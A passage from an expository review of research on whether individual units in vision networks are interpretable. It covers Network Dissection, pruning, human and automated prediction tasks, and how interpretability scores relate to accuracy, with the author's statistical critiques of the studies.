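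The report that selectivity also fell in mixtures of units needs qualifying for the same reason. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that gave the highest selectivity. Averaged over the network, that maximum fell as the penalty grew, but it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. In those layers, the penalty may have moved some selectivity from single units into mixtures without removing it.

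In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben uses these results to argue that selective units are not needed for good performance. He also doubts that Network Dissection's detectors represent concepts. In his view, a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing it impairs what the network can do with that concept. An IoU above 0.04 is weak evidence for the first condition and no evidence for the second. If he is right, we have little reason to expect the number of detectors to predict accuracy.

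His argument about removal goes too far, however, because the effect of removing units one at a time does not predict the effect of removing them together. Because removing one unit usually does little damage, he infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably only slightly reduce its ability to recognise airplanes. But in the 2018 ablation study of AlexNet, removing the ten units that mattered most for a class did far more damage to that class than removing one unit usually did.

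### Detectors in a pruned ResNet-50

Pruning changes a network in a different way, by deleting many of its weights. Large networks can often lose most of their weights without becoming less accurate. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, asked whether the deleted weights matter for interpretability, and considered three possible answers:

- Pruning has no effect on interpretability until accuracy falls.
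- It makes units easier to interpret, because superfluous weights obscure a simpler function underneath.
- It makes them harder to interpret, because a smaller network has to compress its concepts.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and pruned it in rounds, each time removing 20% of the remaining weights, resetting the others to their values from early in training, and training the network again. After $k$ rounds, a share of $0.8^k$ of the weights is left, or 17% after eight rounds and 11% after ten. They removed individual weights and kept all 2,048 of the units they dissected, which avoids the differences in layer size that complicate comparisons between architectures. They repeated the procedure from three random starting points and used a slightly stricter IoU cutoff of 0.05.

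Accuracy matched the original network's as long as at least 16.8% of the weights remained. It was one percentage point lower with 10% left, and then fell more steeply. The number of detectors and the number of different concepts also held steady until about 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually. This supports the first answer. Pruning also did not make units easier to interpret, so the superfluous weights had not been obscuring any detectors.

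Many units kept detecting the same concept, although the network trained again almost from the beginning after each round of pruning. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable. About 70% of those, or a little over half of the original detectors, detected the same concept as before.

Of all the experiments on detector counts, the pruning experiment shows the closest agreement between detectors and accuracy, since both began to fall at about the same point. Objects and scenes were the most likely concepts to disappear, and Frankle and Bau suggest that losing them may be part of why accuracy fell. But pruning removes weights, and having too few weights could reduce both accuracy and the number of detectors without one loss causing the other. Detector counts and accuracy did not change together when batch normalization was added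 to AlexNet, so their agreement under pruning need not hold for other changes to a network.

Frankle and Bau tested only one architecture and one kind of pruning. Removing entire units could have a different effect. It might leave too few units for all the concepts, or remove mostly unlabeled units and so raise the share of detectors. They also reset weights to an early point in training, which may matter because it lets the network learn new concepts. The more usual method keeps the trained weights and adjusts them only briefly.

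*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reset the weights that remained after pruning to their random starting values. Some units already matched simple concepts such as colours before any retraining. This is probably because earlier rounds of training had determined which weights to delete, so the pattern of deletions contained some of what the network had learned. A unit can therefore match a concept, at least one as simple as a colour, in a network that cannot yet classify photographs well.

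## Newer measures of unit interpretability set against accuracy

Network Dissection can label a unit only if Broden includes a label for what the unit responds to. Newer measures avoid this limit by having people look at photographs that activate a unit and predict which new photograph will also activate it. By this standard, GoogLeNet, which came fourth of five in the 2017 ranking of architectures, does at least as well as much newer and more accurate networks.

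### Averages instead of counts

Judy Borowski and others introduced the prediction task in 2021. A participant sees nine photographs that activate a unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each extreme, and picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating set. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. Participants don't have to name what the unit detects, so a detector for the legs of wooden stools can score as well as a lamp detector.

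In this task, a unit's activation for a photograph is the mean over its activation map, so it doesn't matter where in the photograph the unit is active, as it would for IoU. A unit that is active all over a photograph of a beach, not only on the sand, can still be easy to predict.

A network's score is the average over the $N$ units tested, where $s_k$ is the score of unit $k$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k$$

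Unlike a count of unique detectors, this average doesn't rise just because a layer has more units. It can even fall while the number of clear units grows, as in two invented layers:

| Invented layer | Units | Units that score 0.95 | Units that score 0.70 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.80 |
| wide | 400 | 100 | 300 | 0.76 |

The average also differs from the detector ratio because repeated concepts do not lower it. For example, ten units that detect dogs can each have a high prediction score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore measures repeated concepts separately, with an automated measure called redundancy, alongside measures of how clear a unit's theme is, how many distinct meanings it has and how similar two concepts are.

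### Nine networks tested on people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the prediction task to ask whether larger networks and larger training sets make units easier to understand. They had reason to expect so, since more units should ease superposition. They chose nine networks:

| Network | Why it was in the comparison |
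|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | the oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million weights |
| ResNet-50 | the reference for several of the others |
| WideResNet-50 | wider layers |
| DenseNet-201 | more layers |
| Robust ResNet-50 | training against tiny image changes designed to fool the network |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | pre-training on 400 million images with captions |
| ViT-B/32 | a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another |
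| CLIP ViT-B/32 | the same design, pre-trained on 400 million images with captions |
| ConvNeXt-B | a recent convolutional design with 89 million weights |

The researchers drew 84 units from each network, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the large late layers did not dominate the sample. Thirty people judged each unit. Each participant answered 40 questions, so each network needed 84 × 30 / 40 = 63 participants who passed the attention checks. In all, the study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 76,000 of them passed the checks.

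People were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The vision transformers and ConvNeXt scored below it. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to about 85%, but the prediction scores did not depend on it.

A second version of the task replaced the reference photographs with synthetic images. An optimisation procedure creates each image by adjusting its pixels until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. These images helped people less than photographs did for every network, and scores with them did decline as network accuracy rose. Researchers had developed the procedure mainly on GoogLeNet, which could have favoured that network, although Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the procedure's most important settings separately for each unit.

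The study could have missed small differences. Its designers aimed to detect a gap of ten percentage points between two networks, the size they considered relevant in practice. In their pilot study the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, so an average over 84 units has a standard error of

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{84}} \approx 1.6$$

points, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 2.3. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, a gap well within that noise. A gain of three or four points from greater scale could easily have gone unnoticed, but a large one could not.

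ResNet and DenseNet ranked above GoogLeNet in 2017, but not on the prediction task. The prediction task used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 instead of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, and the 2017 counts came only from the last convolutional layer. Still, one would expect this result if much of ResNet's 2017 lead came from its 2,048 units.

To test how well people understand a unit beyond its strongest responses, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with the same reference images but new photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations. Scores already dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy. The 80% score, like a Network Dissection label, therefore describes only a unit's strongest responses.

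One explanation for why batch normalization makes units less clear is that it makes them active more often, which assumes that a unit is clearer when it is usually inactive. In the same data, Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a unit's score and the share of its activations that were zero or below, which weakens this explanation.

### Replacing the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, gave the same task to a program instead. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers had tuned to match human judgements.

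Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating images and $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones. For a new image $q$, let $s(q, E)$ be its average similarity to the images in a set $E$. The program computes how much closer the image is to the strong set than to the weak one,

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

and turns the comparison between the two new images $q^+$ and $q^-$ into a probability of choosing correctly:

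$$p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such questions.

The published value of $\alpha$, 0.16, cannot be right if the formula is taken literally. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the difference in square brackets is at most 4 and $p$ could never exceed 0.66, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. Presumably the program divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying. For example, if the strongly activating image has $\Delta = 0.25$ and the weakly activating one has $\Delta = -0.08$, the difference is 0.33, and dividing it by 0.16 gives $p \approx 0.89$.

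Zimmermann and colleagues set $\alpha$ using a random 5% of the human data from 2023, then checked the score against all of it. The automated and human averages correlated at 0.98 across networks. Across single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 possible given the noise in about 30 human answers per unit.

They also used the score to predict how interpretable untested units would be. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The predicted averages were 0.99 for the highest-scoring units in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the lowest-scoring ones. They then tested these units on 236 new participants, whose scores were close to the predictions, with a correlation of 0.85. This supports the score more strongly than the first check did, because they selected the units before collecting the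 human answers.

### 835 networks and 70 million units

Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated score to rate every unit outside the first and last layers of 835 networks, more than 70 million units in total. Nearly all the networks came from the timm library, and all were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest.

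The best units score about the same in every network, near 0.95. Networks differ mainly in their worst units. Some networks have a separate group of units that score just above 0.5, which means their example images barely help predict the units' responses.

More accurate networks had lower average scores. The correlation was −0.54 in the paper's chart and −0.5 in its text, so accuracy accounts for 25% to 30% of the variation in the average score. Nine networks had been too few to show this relationship.

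However, this is a correlation across trained networks, and newer networks differ from older ones in design, size and training recipe all at once. Many of the 835 networks are probably variants of one another, so the evidence is weaker than 835 independent networks would provide.

Zimmermann and colleagues then followed a single ResNet-50 through 100 passes of training on ImageNet, which removes the differences in design. The average interpretability score of its units jumped to about 0.93 during the first pass, then fell for the rest of training while accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which people find easy, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, the units scored above chance, apparently because many of them respond to colour.

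That finding also distinguishes the new score from the old counts. In the 2017 comparison, the untrained AlexNet came last, and object detectors appeared only after about one pass through the training photographs. A network with many colour detectors can have a high average prediction score and few object detectors. Part of the fall in the score during training may therefore occur because units come to respond to complicated things instead of simple ones, without each unit responding to more unrelated things.

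#### Width and batch normalization in the large comparison

Wider layers had higher average scores. Zimmermann and colleagues sorted layers into five groups by their width relative to the rest of their network. For convolutional and linear layers, the group averages rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.94, but for batch normalization layers the correlation was only 0.41. An average does not grow just because a layer has more units, so the result for convolutional and linear layers supports the superposition account better than the higher detector counts of the wide AlexNets do. But five group averages hide most of the variation, and wide layers also tend to be at particular depths.

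Batch normalization layers also scored slightly lower than convolutional layers, but this is not further evidence that batch normalization harms interpretability, because a convolutional layer and the batch normalization layer directly after it must have equal scores. As with the IoU, a positive rescaling and a shift leave the score unchanged, because the same photographs come out on top and at the bottom. If the multiplier is negative, the strong and weak sets swap, but so do the two new images, and the difference in square brackets in the formula for $p$ stays the same. The gap can only come from layers that do not form such pairs, or from networks that contain only one of the two kinds. In the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues trained, the scores of the two kinds of layer changed alike during the first pass.

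The 2024 study does not report the relevant comparison, between networks trained with and without batch normalization. If its 835 networks include both versions of VGG-16, the existing scores would be enough to make this comparison.

### A shortcut in the prediction task

A participant can sometimes answer correctly without understanding the unit. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn and so does one of the two new images, the participant can pick the other by elimination.

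Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal little about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

Colin and colleagues subtract these baselines from the 2023 scores and conclude that the ranking of the two networks reverses. The reversal depends on how the scores are corrected. It would be equally reasonable to divide each network's gain over its baseline by the largest gain possible, since a network with a higher baseline can gain less.

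| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the baseline | 23 points | about 26 points |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 58% | 57% |

The networks score equally by the second method. The control experiment convincingly shows that scores of 80% overstate how well people understand units, but not that the vision transformer has clearer units. The shortcut probably affects the automated score too, because the formula for $p$ compares the new images with the weak set as well as the strong one.

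### Six vision transformers, scored by learned features

Colin and colleagues designed a different test for their own comparison. For each network, they trained a sparse autoencoder, as Bereska and colleagues did, and scored its features rather than single units. The autoencoder had ten times as many features as the layer had units, so a layer of 768 units yielded 7,680 features. Each feature usually involves many units.

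Scoring learned features instead of units limits what the study can show about single units. When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's axes, four fifths of its unique detectors disappeared, but a sparse autoencoder could still find the same features in the rotated layer. A score based on learned features could therefore miss any effect of batch normalization on the alignment between concepts and units.

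The six networks are vision transformers. Two learned from ImageNet labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. For each network, Colin and colleagues selected the three features that contributed most to the prediction on each of 559 ImageNet photographs. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network.

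In the first task, participants saw a feature's strongest images, with heat maps of where it was active, and clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it. Let $p$ be the share of the photograph's pixels on which the feature is less active than at the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the photograph's mean activation. For a click above the mean, the score is

$$0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

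and a matching formula covers clicks below it. With $p_\mu = 0.6$ and $p = 0.9$, the score is 0.875. Fixing 0.5 at the mean activation puts features that are active in one spot and features that are active almost everywhere on a common scale.

In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words. A separate image-and-text model rated how well each description fitted the feature's images (plausibility), and a language model rated how similar the participants' descriptions were to each other (agreement). The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

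| Network | Training | Clicking task | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

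All four foundation models were more accurate on ImageNet than ViT-B/16, which has the same size, but scored lower on every interpretability measure. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, which was not significant (p = 0.33). The correlations with plausibility and agreement were −0.60 and −0.48, also not significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "orthogonal to task performance".

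Six networks are too few to support that conclusion. With six, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be significant. A rough 95% interval around −0.48 runs from −0.93 to 0.54, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or fairly strongly positive. If the true correlation were −0.59, the rank correlation in the chart of the 835 networks, a study of six networks would find a significant result only about one time in five.

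The six networks also fall into two groups, which causes the same problem as in the plots of transfer accuracy, but here the more accurate group has the lower interpretability scores.

Networks whose features are active in small areas of the image scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the clicking task (p = 0.011). Colin and colleagues computed more than two dozen correlations on the same six networks, so a few could be significant by chance, but the correlation with concentrated activity was significant for all three measures. The link is also plausible, because people can more easily point to a feature that is active in one place. DINOv3, whose developers trained it to keep its features local, scored almost 9 points higher on the clicking task than DINOv2.

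### Training neighbouring units to be similar

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, changed the training instead of comparing finished networks. They arranged the units of each layer on a grid and added a term that penalises neighbours for having different weights:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \|w_i - w_j\|^2$$

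The sum runs over all pairs of neighbours $i$ and $j$ on the grid. Three small vision transformers (ViT-S/16) were trained on 100 ImageNet classes for each of three values of $\alpha$.

Each unit's score measures how unevenly its activity is spread over the classes. If $H$ is the entropy of that spread and $H_{\max}$ is the entropy of a perfectly even one, the score is $(H_{\max} - H)/H_{\max}$. It is 0 for a unit equally active on all classes and 1 for a unit active on only one. The average score was 0.234 without the extra term and 0.236 with the strongest version of it, a difference well within the range expected by chance. A unit equally active on about 34 of the 100 classes and silent on the rest would score about the same.

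The effect of groups of units did change. For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 units most active for that class and copied their activations from a photograph of the class into the network's processing of another photograph. Without the extra term, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units. With the strongest version of the term, the ratio was 2.79. The extremely small p-value for this difference comes from a test that treats 20 classes in the same network as independent. A test on the three training runs gave p = 0.08.

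Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. Ranka and colleagues argue that unit-level scores miss a real gain in interpretability. It is too early to call this a gain in interpretability, because no person tried to interpret the groups. Their unit score also uses only classes, so it would miss a unit that had become a cleaner detector for something that isn't a class, such as wheels.

### Whether single-meaning units help or hurt accuracy

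Researchers disagree about what the negative correlations mean. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote of "modern models sacrificing interpretability for accuracy", which implies a trade-off. Superposition could explain it, since a network that packs in more features may classify better but have units that are harder to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos's experiments also suggest a trade-off, since raising class selectivity during training lowered accuracy.

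Colin and colleagues dispute the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. They argue that models can have both if they are trained for both, and offer DINOv3 as an encouraging example.

The claim that clear units help accuracy has the weakest support, because it rests mainly on the 2017 transfer plots. The claim that they hurt accuracy is supported by an intervention, but only for class selectivity. Widening layers may ease the conflict between clear units and accuracy, since wider layers scored higher in the large comparison.

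A better test would need to measure how many meanings a unit has, which the prediction task does poorly. If a unit responds to dogs and cars, its nine reference images will probably show both, so a participant will easily pick a new image of a dog.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) measures more directly how many meanings a unit has. The method clusters the 50 image patches that activate a unit most strongly, then checks whether the clusters are well separated, match different classes and have different names. In a ResNet-50, units in the last stage scored as more polysemantic than units in the stage before.

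One of the three checks has a faulty baseline. To estimate how well separated the clusters would be by chance, Gupta and Kumar rotate the patches' positions in the space where they form clusters. Rotation preserves all distances, so the rotated patches form the same clusters, and the comparison can't distinguish a unit with two clear meanings from one without. They also examine only one network, so their results don't show how the index relates to accuracy.

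The most direct experiment would train networks for high prediction scores and measure the effect on accuracy. This would require a version of the automated score that training can optimise step by step, which Zimmermann and colleagues named in 2024 as a goal for future work. They also warned that developers might build networks that score very well but whose inner workings remain as obscure to people as before.
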